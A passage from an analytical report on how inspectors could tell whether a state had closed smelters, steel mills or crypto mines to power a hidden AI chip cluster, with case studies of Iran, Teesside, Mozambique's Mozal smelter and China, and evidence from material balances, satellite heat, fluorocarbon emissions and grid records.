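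Splitting water takes far more electricity per tonne, because hydrogen is so light. At about 1.9 volts, a plant uses roughly 50 MWh per tonne, so one making 20,000 tonnes a year would draw 114 MW. Few plants of that size exist, and owners often pair them with wind or solar farms, so the load then varies with the weather.

The table compares these plants with the example smelter. The last column counts H100s as before, with cooling included.

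| Plant | Tonnes a year | MWh per tonne | Average MW | Pattern of use | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelter | 250,000 | 14.5 | 414 | Steady | 265,000 |
| Hydrogen from water | 20,000 | 50 | 114 | Steady or weather-dependent | 73,000 |
| Zinc refinery | 250,000 | 3.0 | 86 | Mostly steady | 55,000 |
| Blast-furnace steelworks | 1,000,000 | At most 0.58–0.87 | At most 66–100 | Largely self-generated | At most 43,000–64,000 |
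| Chlorine plant | 183,000 | 2.79 | 58 | Mostly steady | 37,000 |
| Arc-furnace steel mill | 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 51 | Bursts | 33,000 |

Only the smelter uses enough power to run 100,000 H100s, the higher of the two proposed cluster caps. All the other plants, except perhaps the blast-furnace works, use enough to run more than 10,000, the lower cap. A state would have to close several of these other plants to free as much power as one smelter, and each closure would leave its own evidence.

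### Iran's steel mills

Iranian steelmakers mostly strip the oxygen from ore with natural gas and then melt the iron in arc furnaces. An economist quoted by Al Jazeera (2026) named two steelmakers, Mobarakeh and Khuzestan, as the country's largest electricity users. Iran has been short of power for years, and the government often makes industry bear the shortage. Industrial zones shut temporarily as early as the winter of 2020–21, when homes needed the gas that power stations burn.

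In 2025 the power restrictions on steelmakers began on 4 April and reached 90% by mid-May, according to SteelRadar's *Iran's steel production dropped by 4.8% in spring 2025*. In July Vahid Yaghoubi of the Iranian Steel Producers Association said that almost all the mills had shut. Iran International's *Iran's steel industry grinds to a halt due to electricity cuts* (2025) reports that the Energy Ministry had asked for control of power stations that steel companies had built for themselves, so some companies could not use their own electricity. The restrictions returned in 2026, at around 80% for five to six months, according to Tehran Times' *Steel production continues despite 80% energy restrictions*.

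Steel output fell much less than these percentages suggest. It dropped by 4.8% in the spring of 2025, and by 10.6% in the six months to September 2026 (Tehran Times, *Steel production falls 10.6% in H1*). War damage caused part of the second drop. The mills had kept running on their own power stations and expensive electricity from the energy exchange. Mobarakeh alone has units of 914 and 250 MW, according to Argus Media, although air strikes damaged parts of them in 2026.

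The lost steel gives a better measure of the electricity freed. Plants made a little over 13 million tonnes of semi-finished steel in those six months, so the 10.6% fall was about 1.5 million tonnes. Melting that much would have taken an average of about 155 MW, and the whole process, including ore treatment and rolling, uses more. Iran International compares the industry's total electricity use with the losses on the national grid, officially 13% of generation. If the two are equal, the industry uses about 5 GW, or 1.5 MWh per tonne, and the missing steel would account for about 520 MW. An 80% cut in 5 GW would have freed 4 GW, about eight times as much, so an outsider who took the announced restriction at face value would greatly overestimate the power available for other uses.

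### How much power did Iran's bitcoin mines use?

Iran licenses bitcoin mines, but most miners operate without a licence, often on subsidised electricity. Officials have given much higher estimates of their power use than miners or independent analysts.

In May 2021, Iran's 50 licensed crypto mines used 209 MW, and 85% of mining was unlicensed, according to Fortune (2021). If that share refers to electricity, the total was about 1,400 MW. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) reports that by 2025 the state grid company, Tavanir, put illegal mining alone at nearly 2,000 MW, or about 5% of national consumption. Another official, cited by ForkLog, put it at more than 1,400 MW. bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) reports that a seizure campaign had removed about 800 MW of machines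 and that perhaps three times as many were still running, which would imply 2,400 MW.

In early 2021 Omid Alavi, who runs an Iranian mining services company, gave TRT World a far lower figure (*Why is Bitcoin being blamed for power outages across Iran?*). He said that mining used only 300 MW and that officials were blaming miners for problems caused by an outdated grid. Alavi had a commercial interest in a low figure, and Tavanir had a reason to blame miners for blackouts.

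Independent estimates measure computing instead of electricity. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) put Iran at about 9 exahashes per second before the air strikes of February 2026 and about 2 afterwards. One exahash is a billion billion guesses at the bitcoin puzzle. Older machines that draw 1.4 kW make about 14 trillion guesses a second, so reaching 9 exahashes per second would take about 640,000 of them, drawing 900 MW. Recent 3.3 kW machines are about eight times as fast and would need only about 270 MW. Philpot's estimate might miss miners who route their connections through other countries, but it is hard to reconcile with 2,000 MW.

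Tavanir's best evidence of illegal mining came when Iran lost its internet connection during the 2025 conflict with Israel. National electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW, and Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 of the illegal machines going offline. Miners need a connection, so they probably caused some of the drop. But offices and factories may also have closed during the fighting, and Tavanir may have calculated the number of machines from the drop itself. An internet outage would not reveal a hidden AI cluster, which can train a model without the public internet.

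An estimate of one to two gigawatts matches the official figures, but independent data suggest the real total was probably below one gigawatt by early 2026.

### How inspectors found the illegal mines

Inspectors relied heavily on informants. Tavanir set up a public reporting line and paid rewards of up to 200 million tomans, about $2,300. Fortune reports that the authorities also used spies, who found machines in places including homes and mosques. Unusually high electricity use and surveillance cameras on abandoned buildings also raised suspicion. In the southern city of Ahvaz, residents complained about falling voltage before officials found 108 machines in an abandoned factory.

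Most of the farms were small. ForkLog reports that the authorities closed 104 in Tehran province and seized 1,465 machines, an average of 14 per farm. According to Iran International, a Tavanir official estimated that there were 700,000 illegal machines, which would fill about 50,000 farms of that size. Either the raids missed much larger sites or the official's estimate is too high.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be easier to find than these farms, because it would draw about 16 MW in one place, as much as nearly 5,000 mining machines. But the Tavanir official in charge said illegal mines were especially hard to identify in large industrial areas. ForkLog reports that most illegal miners posed as industrial plants to get cheaper electricity. A former factory with a large electricity supply is therefore the kind of site where Iran's methods worked least well.

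Penalties for illegal cryptocurrency mining may soon become harsher. On 2 December 2026 parliament approved the first article of a bill that would make illegal miners pay two to four times the value of the energy they used, according to *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Prime. The state would confiscate their machines, and repeat offenders could go to prison.

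### Who owns the mines?

Only part of the ownership is public. TRT World reports that a licensed mine at Rafsanjan, which Tavanir closed temporarily in early 2021, was a joint Iranian-Chinese operation. Officials alleged that it was using 175 MW.

The state or the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with large business interests, allegedly runs many of the illegal mines. Philpot calls Iranian mining "state-linked" and a way around sanctions, but offers no evidence about individual mines. The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and accused it of processing hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Guards. Even if true, that accusation would not show who owned the mining machines, because it concerns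 payments.

There is also no evidence that the government cut power to steel mills in order to supply mines. Officials said the cuts were meant to keep homes supplied, and they were trying to shut the illegal mines at the same time.

### Teesside: a new connection on old steelworks land

The Redcar steelworks at Teesside, which made iron in a blast furnace, closed in 2015. The site, now called Teesworks, covers about 4,500 acres (1,800 hectares). By November 2026 contractors had demolished more than 38 of its structures and cleaned up about 392 acres, according to BDC Magazine's *From steelworks to clean energy* (2026).

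The local council approved a data center on the land in August 2025. BP had wanted to make hydrogen from natural gas on part of the same site, but the two projects were incompatible, according to *H2Teesside vs South Tees Data Centre* by the law firm CMS. BP then withdrew. The planning documents describe a data center of more than 462,000 square metres, according to ITPro's *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans*. That is more than three times the floor area planned at Massena. In late 2026 it was still only a plan. Eastern Eye's *National Grid deal brings UK's largest AI datacentre project a step closer* mentions interest from American AI companies but no tenant.

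Most of the power would come from a new connection. The Construction Index's *UK's largest substation planned in Teesside* gives the capacity of the estate's existing private network as 360 megavolt-amperes (MVA), of which 200 are free. For a data center, one MVA is roughly one megawatt, so the spare capacity could run about 128,000 H100s. That would exceed the looser cluster cap, but the developers want much more power. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, plans a substation with another 1,440 MVA by the end of 2029, 14 years after the steelworks closed. The local mayor gives a figure of 3.2 GW, but Eastern Eye notes that the figure in National Grid's project information is only "more than 1GW".

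The existing network is small, as expected at a blast-furnace site, although its owner may have changed it since 2015. The Hawesville smelter had a 482 MW connection on a sixth of the land. Teesworks is attractive because 275 and 400 kilovolt lines already cross it. A new substation still takes years to build, and this one needs 29.5 hectares, so inspectors could see it from above long before the data center opened.

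A few kilometres away, the Wilton International chemical complex is a closer parallel to a smelter. Its main owner, the utility Sembcorp, has spare land and electricity because its petrochemical customers have declined, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Data centers* (2026). Sembcorp Energy UK plans a data center there that would use the site's large grid connection and its own power stations. Those stations can supply customers directly, so public grid records might not show the switch from a closed chemical plant to a data center.

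## Mozal in Mozambique: the records a smelter closure leaves

The Mozal aluminium smelter, outside Mozambique's capital, Maputo, stopped production on 15 March 2026. It had drawn about 950 MW, more than twice as much as the example smelter. With a fifth of that set aside for cooling, the rest would run about 609,000 H100s, six times the looser of the two proposed cluster caps. There is no sign that anyone wanted the electricity for a data center. Mozal is a good test of the evidence a closure leaves because it was the country's largest industrial plant and made all of its primary aluminium, so its closure should stand out in national statistics if any does.

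### Why it closed

South32, an Australian mining company, owns 63.7% of Mozal. A South African state development company holds 32.4% and the Mozambican government 3.9%, according to Business Day's *South32 puts Mozal Aluminium on care and maintenance amid power woes* (2026). Most of the smelter's power came from the Cahora Bassa dam on the Zambezi, which HCB operates. Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, bought electricity from Mozambique, sold it to the smelter and supplied the rest when the dam could not provide enough.

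That contract expired in March 2026. Club of Mozambique's *Negotiations on Mozal power break down* quotes South32's chief executive, Graham Kerr, as saying that the Mozambican authorities wanted to cut the supply to 350 MW and double the price. Club of Mozambique's *Aluminium exports hit record $1.347 B in 2025, up 20% YoY* reports that the only formal offer came from Eskom, at nearly $100 per MWh. Mozal used about 8.3 TWh a year at 950 MW, so at that price it would have paid about $830 million a year, or 62% of its 2025 export earnings. allAfrica's *South32 Recorded Costs of 117 Million Dollars As Result of Mozal Shutdown* (2026) reports that Eskom had been earning about 5 billion rand a year from the smelter. That is about 600 rand per MWh, or roughly $35.

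South32 put the plant on "care and maintenance", keeping the equipment in a condition that would allow a restart. Kerr had earlier said a restart would take three to four years and doubted that it would ever happen. Diarra (2026), in *Mozambique IMF Decision Slips to December*, reported on 24 November that Mozal was still shut and had no restart date. South32 is selling other aluminium assets to Alcoa for up to $5.6 billion, but the deal excludes Mozal (Diarra, 2026, *South32 Alcoa Sale Skips Mozambique Smelter*).

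### Signs before the current went off

The earliest evidence of the closure came from maintenance. The carbon lining of a cell wears out after some years, so a smelter that is meant to keep running always has crews replacing linings. In August 2025, seven months before the current went off, South32 announced that it would stop this work at Mozal and stand down the contractors who did it. It also wrote down the smelter's value in its accounts by $372 million, to $68 million.

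South32 then stopped buying raw materials. In its *Mozal Aluminium update* of 16 December 2025, it gave 15 March as the approximate closing date and said it had not bought the materials it would need after that. Kerr told Business Day in February that purchases had stopped in December. Engineering News' *South32 Mozambique smelter wind-down to impact jobs, potentially Eskom* calls these materials "long lead items", because the plant has to order them months ahead.

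A smelter of Mozal's size needs about 1.07 million tonnes of alumina a year. If each ship carried 40,000 tonnes, one would have arrived about every two weeks. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, so an analyst abroad could have counted the arrivals within days and seen them become less frequent in early 2026, while the smelter was still at full load. According to its *Mozal Aluminium Placed on Care & Maintenance* (2026), South32 now sells that alumina to other customers. The exporting country's customs data should therefore show the same change, which would help if the importing country's data are late or unreliable.

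The manager of the industrial park beside the smelter estimated that 25 companies there depended on it. By 13 March at least five had closed, mostly those closest to production. Others had to stay open until the last day because they had a role in shutting the plant down safely, according to RTP's *Maior indústria moçambicana encerrou atividade no domingo*.

Mozal had 1,088 direct employees at the end of 2025, and its suppliers reportedly employed about 4,000 people. RTP's *Fundição Mozal rendeu quase 0,5% das receitas do Estado moçambicano em 2025* (2026) quotes a union leader who said in May that about 3,000 of the suppliers' workers had still not received severance pay. Those workers had a grievance and a reason to talk to reporters, as the union at Alcasa in Venezuela did.

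### A false alarm in the output figures

As with Tiwai Point, an inspector could check whether a smelter is using its electricity to make metal by dividing its electricity use by its output. Mozal produced 355,000 tonnes in the year to June 2025, according to news reports. At 950 MW year-round, that is 23.4 MWh per tonne, far more than any commercial smelter uses. If the plant needed only about 15 MWh per tonne, some 350 MW would be unaccounted for, enough to run about 220,000 H100s.

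The 355,000 tonnes is almost certainly only South32's share of the metal. SMM's *Mozal Aluminium Enters Care and Maintenance Due to Power Supply Issues* (2026) puts the plant's capacity at about 580,000 tonnes a year. If 355,000 tonnes is 63.7% of the output, the whole plant made about 557,000 tonnes and used 14.9 MWh per tonne, which is normal. Aluminium exports of $1.347 billion in 2025 also fit the larger output, because they work out to about $2,400 per tonne for 557,000 tonnes, close to the market price that year, but $3,800 per tonne for 355,000.

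An analyst who compares a company's metal with a plant's electricity will find hidden megawatts at any smelter with more than one owner.

With this correction, the figures for Mozal's last months are consistent. RTP reports output of 248,000 tonnes for the nine months to March 2026, 6% less than a year before. The plant operated for 258 of the 274 days, which alone would cut output by 5.8%. So it ran at nearly full rate until the end, although nobody had relined its cells since August. South32 (2026) confirms in its quarterly report of 22 April that the smelter beat its production target by 3%.

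According to allAfrica, South32's annual output from Mozal fell by 30%, to 248,000 tonnes, but its sales fell by only 22%. If the sales figure is in tonnes and the company had sold all its output the year before, it sold roughly 29,000 tonnes from stock, equivalent to about 45,000 tonnes for the whole plant, or one month's production. Metal could therefore have kept leaving the site for about a month after the last cell shut down.

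### What the national statistics missed

The park manager claimed that Mozal accounted for 49% of Mozambique's manufacturing, and that manufacturing made up a tenth of the economy. April to June 2026 was the first quarter in which the smelter made nothing. Jornal Económico's *Economia moçambicana cresce há três trimestres e acima da previsão* (2026) reports that, according to the official accounts for that quarter, manufacturing was down 11.2% on the year before, while the whole economy grew by 1.7%.

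These figures cannot both be right. If half of manufacturing had disappeared, the other half would have had to grow by 74% in a year for the total to fall by only 11.2%. The share the manager gave was most likely far too high. National accounts count the value a plant adds to its inputs, and a smelter that buys all its alumina and a lot of electricity adds much less than its sales suggest. Mozal made a small loss in 2025. The statisticians may also have estimated part of the quarter from earlier data.

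Even a fall of 11.2% would not have pointed to Mozal. Observador's *Economia moçambicana soma terceiro trimestre consecutivo de queda* (2025) reports that manufacturing had fallen by 9.4% in the same quarter a year earlier, when the smelter was running. The country was then recovering from months of violent unrest after the 2024 election. An analyst who looked only at this series would see two bad years in a row and no sign that the country's largest plant had shut between them.

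More strangely, the accounts show that exports rose by 5.1% in the quarter after the closure. RTP's *Queda nas exportações agrava défice da balança comercial de Moçambique em 2025* reports goods exports of $7.794 billion in 2025, so aluminium made up about 17% of them. (Club of Mozambique's *Mozambique unions raise ‘deep concern’ over Mozal shutdown* (2026) gives the metalworkers' union's estimate of around 30%.) If all aluminium exports had stopped, exports of other goods would have had to grow by about 27% for the total to rise by 5.1%. Some of the gap may be metal sold from stock, because the accounts also show that companies ran down their inventories. Gas or coal exports may also have jumped.

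RTP's report also contains an error. It says that total exports fell by 32.3% in 2025, but that exports from large projects fell by 7.1% and all others rose by 1.4%. A total cannot fall by a larger percentage than every one of its parts. Anyone using such data as evidence has to check it line by line.

Electricity statistics were no more help. Mozal bought almost half of the electricity that Mozambique produced, according to the union, yet output of electricity, gas and water rose by 7.1% in the first quarter without it. That branch of the accounts measures production by power stations and utilities, and the dam could keep generating for other buyers. A year earlier, while the smelter was running normally, the branch's output had fallen by 29.4%, possibly because drought had reduced the dam's generation. Consumption statistics would be a better guide, but Mozal bought its power through a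 South African company, so an analyst would first have to find out which country's total included it.

Tax records were too coarse to isolate the effect of Mozal's closure. Mozal's taxes were less than 0.5% of state revenue in 2025. Executive Digest's *Megaprojetos rendem mais de 10% das receitas de Moçambique apesar de quebra* (2026) reports that revenue from large projects had fallen by 21.9% by June 2026, a loss of about 5.3 billion meticais. Based on what Mozal paid in 2025, its closure explains less than a tenth of that loss.

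The closure should eventually show clearly in Eskom's accounts, because Eskom has lost a customer that paid it 5 billion rand a year. But Eskom's financial year ends on 31 March, so the 2025–26 accounts include only two weeks without Mozal. The first full year without it will appear in the accounts to March 2027, which Eskom will publish some months later.

| Public from | Record | What it contained | Time from closure |
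|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | South32 statement | End of cell relining, $372 million write-down | 7 months before |
| 16 December 2025 | South32 notice | Closing date, no raw materials for use after March | 3 months before |
| 13 March 2026 | Interview with the park manager | At least five suppliers already shut | 2 days before |
| 16 March 2026 | Stock exchange notice | Smelter stopped the day before | 1 day after |
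| 22 April to early May 2026 | Quarterly report and press | Output in the last nine months | 5 to 7 weeks after |
| 29 August 2026 | National accounts, April to June | Manufacturing down 11.2% | 5½ months after |
| 26 October 2026 | State revenue from large projects | Down 21.9%, mostly for other reasons | 7 months after |
| 2 December 2026 | National accounts, July to September | Manufacturing in recession | 8½ months after |
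| About March 2027, on the timetable for 2025 | Aluminium exports for 2026 | The fall in export earnings | About a year after |
| After March 2027 | Eskom's accounts | First full year without Mozal's payments | More than a year after |

*Actividade económica volta a contrair em Moçambique* (Caldeira, 2026) reported the third-quarter accounts. Every prompt record in the table that identified the smelter came from South32 or people who worked with it, much as at Hawesville. The official statistics arrived months later and did not identify the smelter separately. In a state that controlled its companies and its press, analysts would have to rely on the physical flows that Mozal's raw material orders affected first.

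### The materials of a 250,000-tonne smelter

A smelter uses nearly fixed amounts of alumina and carbon for each tonne of aluminium, because the chemical reaction sets the proportions. Two molecules of alumina and three atoms of carbon make four atoms of aluminium and three molecules of carbon dioxide, which works out to 1.89 tonnes of alumina and 0.33 tonnes of carbon per tonne of metal. Real plants need a little more alumina, about 1.92 tonnes, because it contains some moisture and impurities and some blows away as dust. They use about 0.42 tonnes of carbon, because part of each carbon block burns in the air and some of the current is wasted.

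| Flow in a year | Per tonne of metal | Example smelter | Mozal, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumina in | 1.92 t | 480,000 t | 1,070,000 t |
| Carbon anodes in | 0.42 t | 105,000 t | 234,000 t |
| Electricity in | 14.5 MWh (Mozal 14.9) | 3.6 TWh | 8.3 TWh |
| Aluminium out | 1 t | 250,000 t | 557,000 t |
| Carbon dioxide from the anodes | 1.5 t | 385,000 t | 858,000 t |

When the example smelter closes, it stops receiving each year's 480,000 tonnes of alumina and 105,000 tonnes of anodes, and stops shipping 250,000 tonnes of metal. The alumina alone would fill about 22 rail wagons of 60 tonnes every day. Many smelters bake their anodes on site, so they would stop receiving petroleum coke and pitch instead of anodes.

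Alumina is a better measure of a smelter's output than electricity, because the alumina needed per tonne of aluminium varies by only 1 or 2%. The electricity needed varies by nearly a fifth, from about 14 MWh per tonne at a modern plant to 16.6 in the old smelters of the Pacific Northwest. An inspector who could weigh the alumina entering the example smelter would know its output to within about 5,000 tonnes a year. Making 5,000 tonnes a year takes about 8 MW, enough to power 5,300 H100s, which is about half the lower of the two proposed cluster caps.

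Running 10,000 H100s on the smelter's supply would mean diverting about 16 MW. The smelter would then make about 9,400 tonnes less metal a year and need 18,000 tonnes less alumina, a difference that a good weighbridge could detect over a full year. But a smelter may hold a month's alumina, about 40,000 tonnes, so an ordinary change in stocks could hide or imitate a diversion of that size for two years. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the stocks at the start and end of each period as well as the deliveries between them. Mozal shows why short periods are unreliable. It made about 113,000 tonnes of metal in 2026 before it closed, using alumina ordered in 2025, so a balance of orders against output for those ten weeks would have shown metal with no alumina to account for it.

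For a whole country, analysts would usually have only trade and production statistics, whose errors can be larger than a smelter.

### Warm roofs

The example smelter gives off around 200 MW of waste heat, day and night, from the halls that hold its cells. When the plant closes, the halls cool to the temperature of their surroundings within days. Thermal cameras on satellites can measure the change.

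The usual public source is the American Landsat satellites, whose thermal sensors record one temperature for each 100-metre square of ground. A potline hall may be 30 metres wide and several hundred long. If its roof is 15 °C warmer than the land around it, a square containing its full width reads only about 4.5 °C warmer. Landsat surface temperatures are typically accurate to within a degree or two, so a fully working hall should stand out, particularly at night, when the sun has not heated other metal roofs, but a hall with a fifth of its cells off might not. The two satellites now in service together pass over each place every eight days, and clouds block the view on some passes.

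The heat that leaves through the roof vents is harder to detect. Thermal sensors measure infrared wavelengths that pass through air, so they detect the warm roof but largely miss the air rising from it. The roof's temperature depends on the ventilation and the weather as well as on the number of working cells.

A data center drawing 414 MW on the same site would release about twice as much heat as the smelter did, so an analyst could not conclude from a warm site that the smelter was working. The location of the heat would be more useful evidence, because the long halls would go cold while a different part of the site, with chillers or fans, warmed up. Commercial thermal cameras that resolve a few metres would separate these areas better than Landsat.

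### Fluorocarbons in the air

Smelters also release two gases that few other industries produce, tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6). When a cell has too little dissolved alumina, the current begins to split the fluoride bath instead. The voltage jumps from about 4 to 30 volts or more, and the fluorine combines with the carbon blocks, forming these gases. Operators call this an anode effect and try to avoid it. The gases last for thousands of years in the atmosphere, so each release adds to a concentration that keeps rising.

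Scientists can estimate emissions of a gas by measuring it at one place and using a weather model to work out where the air came from. Arnold, Manning and colleagues (2018) did this in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, using measurements from Jeju Island, South Korea. They put China's CF4 emissions in 2015 at 4,300 tonnes, plus or minus 2,700. Chinese smelters made about 31 million tonnes of metal that year. If they had released all of that CF4, a plant making 250,000 tonnes of metal a year would have emitted about 34 tonnes, little more than 1% of the margin of error. The true figure is lower, because chip factories also emit CF4. A distant station therefore could not detect the closure of one plant among many.

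CF4 is easier to detect close to the plant. Thirty-four tonnes a year is about one gram a second. In a steady wind of 5 metres a second, the standard plume formula gives roughly 200 parts per trillion of extra CF4 ten kilometres downwind, compared with about 90 already in the air. Good instruments can measure a change of less than one part per trillion. Even a plant with a tenth of those emissions would be easy to detect at that distance if measurements continued for days, because anode effects come in bursts. C2F6 gives a second check, since smelters emit it in a fairly stable ratio to CF4, around one part to ten by weight, and chip factories emit the two gases in a different ratio.

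A data center emits neither gas in normal operation. If a state declared that a smelter was running and inspectors found no CF4 downwind over several weeks, the declaration would be hard to believe. The test works only if there is a sampler inside the country or the plant is near a border. It also can't show how many cells are running, because a badly run smelter at half load may emit more than a well-run one at full load.

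### The metal has to come from somewhere

All this evidence concerns one site. An agreement's members might not know which site to watch, and they could start instead from the country's aluminium, which has to balance:

primary output + recycled metal + imports = domestic use + exports + additions to stocks

If a state shuts a smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year and stops reporting that output, one or more other terms in its aluminium balance must change by 250,000 tonnes in total. That leaves four ways to account for the missing metal.

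If nothing replaces a closed smelter's metal, exports fall or domestic users get less. Mozambique is the clearest example because it had one smelter and sold its metal abroad. Customs data in the buying countries would show the loss, and they don't depend on Mozambique's own statistics. Prices are a poor guide because the world makes roughly 70 million tonnes of primary aluminium a year. The example smelter's output is less than 0.4% of that, and Mozal's is 0.8%. Even the shutdowns in the Pacific Northwest did not visibly raise the price. In a closed market, a shortage might raise the local price above the world price until imports arrived.

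**Other smelters make the aluminium.** Dylan Patel gave this answer for China, but the new smelters would need electricity too. Replacing a plant that uses 14.5 MWh per tonne with a modern one that uses 14 frees only about 14 MW, enough for 9,000 H100s. Replacing a plant as inefficient as the old ones in the Pacific Northwest frees 74 MW, enough for 48,000 H100s. That is well above the lower cluster cap, so it is slightly too strong to say that replacement frees nothing.

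Replacing a smelter with one elsewhere also frees the old site's grid connection. The new smelter may stand beside a remote dam or coal mine whose power could not easily reach the old site, and the data center then gets a substation and lines that would have taken years to build. However, a state with that much unused generation could build the data center beside the dam and leave the smelter alone. Closing a smelter would make sense mainly if the state needed a strong connection quickly or hoped that outsiders would keep listing the old plant as operating. A replacement smelter has long halls, takes several years to build and is easy to see from above.

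If imports or scrap replace the lost aluminium, closing the smelter does free electricity. Imports would free all 414 MW. Remelting scrap takes about 5% of the power that smelting does, so making 250,000 tonnes of recycled metal would use about 20 MW and leave about 390 MW, enough for about 250,000 H100s.

Imported metal appears in both countries' customs data, and the exporter has no reason to falsify its records. Analysts would need to count aluminium in every form, including ingots, sheet, window frames and car parts, because a search limited to primary metal would miss most of these. Scrap is harder to follow, because a country that collects more of its own old cans, cars and buildings leaves little trace in trade data. Without careful sorting, the iron and other metals in scrap make it unsuitable for some products, which limits how much of a smelter's output it can replace. Recycling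 is growing in many countries for ordinary reasons, so a rise in scrap use would prove nothing by itself.

**The state reports output that nobody makes.** The country's balance may then look normal, but the plant's material balance would not. Making the reported 250,000 tonnes would take 480,000 tonnes of alumina. If no alumina arrived, a ship count or a refinery's sales would reveal it. If it did arrive, it would pile up, as unwanted alumina did on a smaller scale at Venezuela's refinery, and a year's worth would fill about 480,000 cubic metres of dry storage. A buyer somewhere would also be missing the metal. Even without records, cold halls and clean air downwind would show that the report was false. Of the four cases, outsiders could prove this one most directly because they could check it in so many independent places.

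### Stocks and weak demand

Two innocent events are the most important alternative explanations for the same figures. The first is a change in stocks. A trader or a state reserve with 250,000 tonnes of metal could replace the smelter's output for a year without changing exports or imports. But stocks run out, and at Mozal they seem to have lasted about a month. An analyst who repeated the calculation over two or three years would find the shortfall unless the stock had been enormous. Solid aluminium weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, so 250,000 tonnes stacked three metres high with aisles would cover about six hectares, most of it probably under roofs.

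Weak demand is harder to deal with. If builders and carmakers buy 250,000 tonnes less aluminium, or manufacturers switch to steel or plastic, a smelter can close without any rise in imports, scrap use or prices. The material balance still holds and every record is true, even though the closure has freed 414 MW.

In that case the four-part argument would not reveal a data center, even if applied correctly. Verifiers can use it to detect a smelter falsely presented as running and to tell whether a country has really given up the metal, but not to learn who uses the electricity afterwards. They would therefore have to trace the power freed by each openly closed smelter. At Mozal that would mean asking HCB and Eskom which customers took the 950 MW after 15 March, then checking whether those customers could plausibly use it.

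## Aluminium smelting in China: would one closure be noticed?

Mozambique had only one smelter, and its closure still took months to appear in the national statistics. China made about 45 million tonnes of aluminium in 2025, roughly 60% of the world's total. Closing a plant like the example smelter, which makes 250,000 tonnes a year, would cut China's output by about 0.6%. Estimates of that output differ by several times that amount, so Patel was probably right that outsiders could not detect such a closure from national figures. His claims about the size of the plant and the ease of replacing its metal were weaker. He also left out the people nearby who would notice, including the factories that buy the smelter's molten metal.

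### An industry at its limit

The government limits China's smelting capacity to 45 million tonnes a year. It imposed the limit in 2017 to curb oversupply and carbon emissions, according to *China's aluminum output hits record while steel sinks*. A Reuters columnist (2026) adds that new smelters were putting increasing strain on the power system. Since then, companies have had to close an old smelter to build a new one of the same capacity. CRU's *Industry Report for Project 618* (2025), which the consultancy wrote for an aluminium company, traces this rule to a 2018 notice from the industry ministry.

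The limit applies to capacity, and smelters can make more than their rated capacity by running their cells better. According to Interfax's *Китай в сентябре увеличил выпуск алюминия на 3,1%*, China made 35.03 million tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of 46.8 million. The consultancy AZ Global, cited by Reuters, estimates that the smelters ran at 99.7% of their effective capacity in August.

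All this took about 584 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to International Aluminium Institute data in AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap* (2026). That is an average of 66 GW, or about 6% of China's electricity. Each tonne took 13.5 MWh on average, less than the 14.5 MWh at the example smelter, because the swap rule has replaced many old plants with efficient new ones. China's data centers use much less, 1.68% of the country's electricity according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough* in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute. That would be about 19 GW.

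### Is there a 5-gigawatt smelter?

A smelter drawing 5 GW would make about 3.2 million tonnes of aluminium a year at 13.5 MWh per tonne, and no single plant seems to come close to that. Tianshan Aluminum's plant at Shihezi, in the north-western region of Xinjiang, is among the largest in China. SMM's *Tianshan Aluminum* (2025) gives its capacity as 1.4 million tonnes a year, so it would draw about 2.2 GW. AlCircle's *Alba ranked as the world's largest aluminium smelter ex-China in 2022* lists a plant in Bahrain as the largest outside China. SMM's *Xinfa's 550,000 mt Aluminum Project in Bingzhun Industrial Park Utilizes Advanced Technology* gives that plant's 2025 capacity as 1.6 million tonnes, so it would draw about 2.5 GW.

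Patel may have been thinking of a company's total capacity, not a single smelter. AlCircle's *Top 5 Primary Aluminium Producers in the World* calls China Hongqiao "the largest aluminium smelter in the world", but its figure of 3.61 million tonnes is the combined capacity of the company's plants. At 13.5 MWh per tonne, they would use 5.6 GW at full capacity, which fits Patel's "north of 5 gigawatts". Several of the plants are in the same part of Shandong province, so someone who counted them as one site might get near his figure.

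The difference matters to inspectors because a state that wanted 5 GW would have to close several plants, each with its own halls, workforce and customers. But it probably would not need that much. Shihezi's power alone could run about 1.4 million H100s, with a fifth set aside for cooling as before, which is fourteen times the looser of the two proposed cluster caps.

### Power stations that belong to smelters

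Chinese smelters generated 331 TWh of their electricity themselves in 2024 and bought 253 TWh. AlCircle gives these as 28.4% and 21.6% of the total, but its total counts the same electricity twice, once by whether it was generated or bought and once by fuel. The correct shares are 57% and 43%, and coal supplied 69% of the electricity rather than the 34.5% AlCircle gives.

The records that could show a site had changed its use depend on where it gets its electricity. A grid company bills only for the electricity it delivers, so its sales cover the 43% of their electricity that smelters buy, an average of about 29 GW. The other 38 GW goes from companies' own power stations to their potlines, and grid staff may see little of it beyond the small amounts that a site imports or exports.

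National electricity totals are more complete. They are meant to include large captive power stations, and the statistics bureau's monthly generation figure covers all industrial enterprises above a set size, so it should include any power station big enough to run a smelter. But the station's output would look the same whether it powered a smelter or a data center. China also publishes electricity consumption by industry, which would not reveal a switch if the owner kept reporting its use as smelting.

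The best-known case is Weiqiao, the group behind China Hongqiao. It built coal power stations around the city of Binzhou, in Shandong, and for years supplied its plants over its own lines, separately from the state grid. The state grid company would have no meter readings from such a network, and only the owner's employees could say who used the electricity. An agreement that relied on public grid records would miss power diverted from a smelter to a data center. Inspectors would need the power station's logs, or a meter on the lines between the station and the smelter.

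Captive coal power has become harder to expand. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, reports that China's goals for energy use and carbon emissions have made it difficult to build power plants first and smelters afterwards. That has pushed some companies, including Weiqiao, towards provinces with hydropower.

### The unlicensed smelters of 2017

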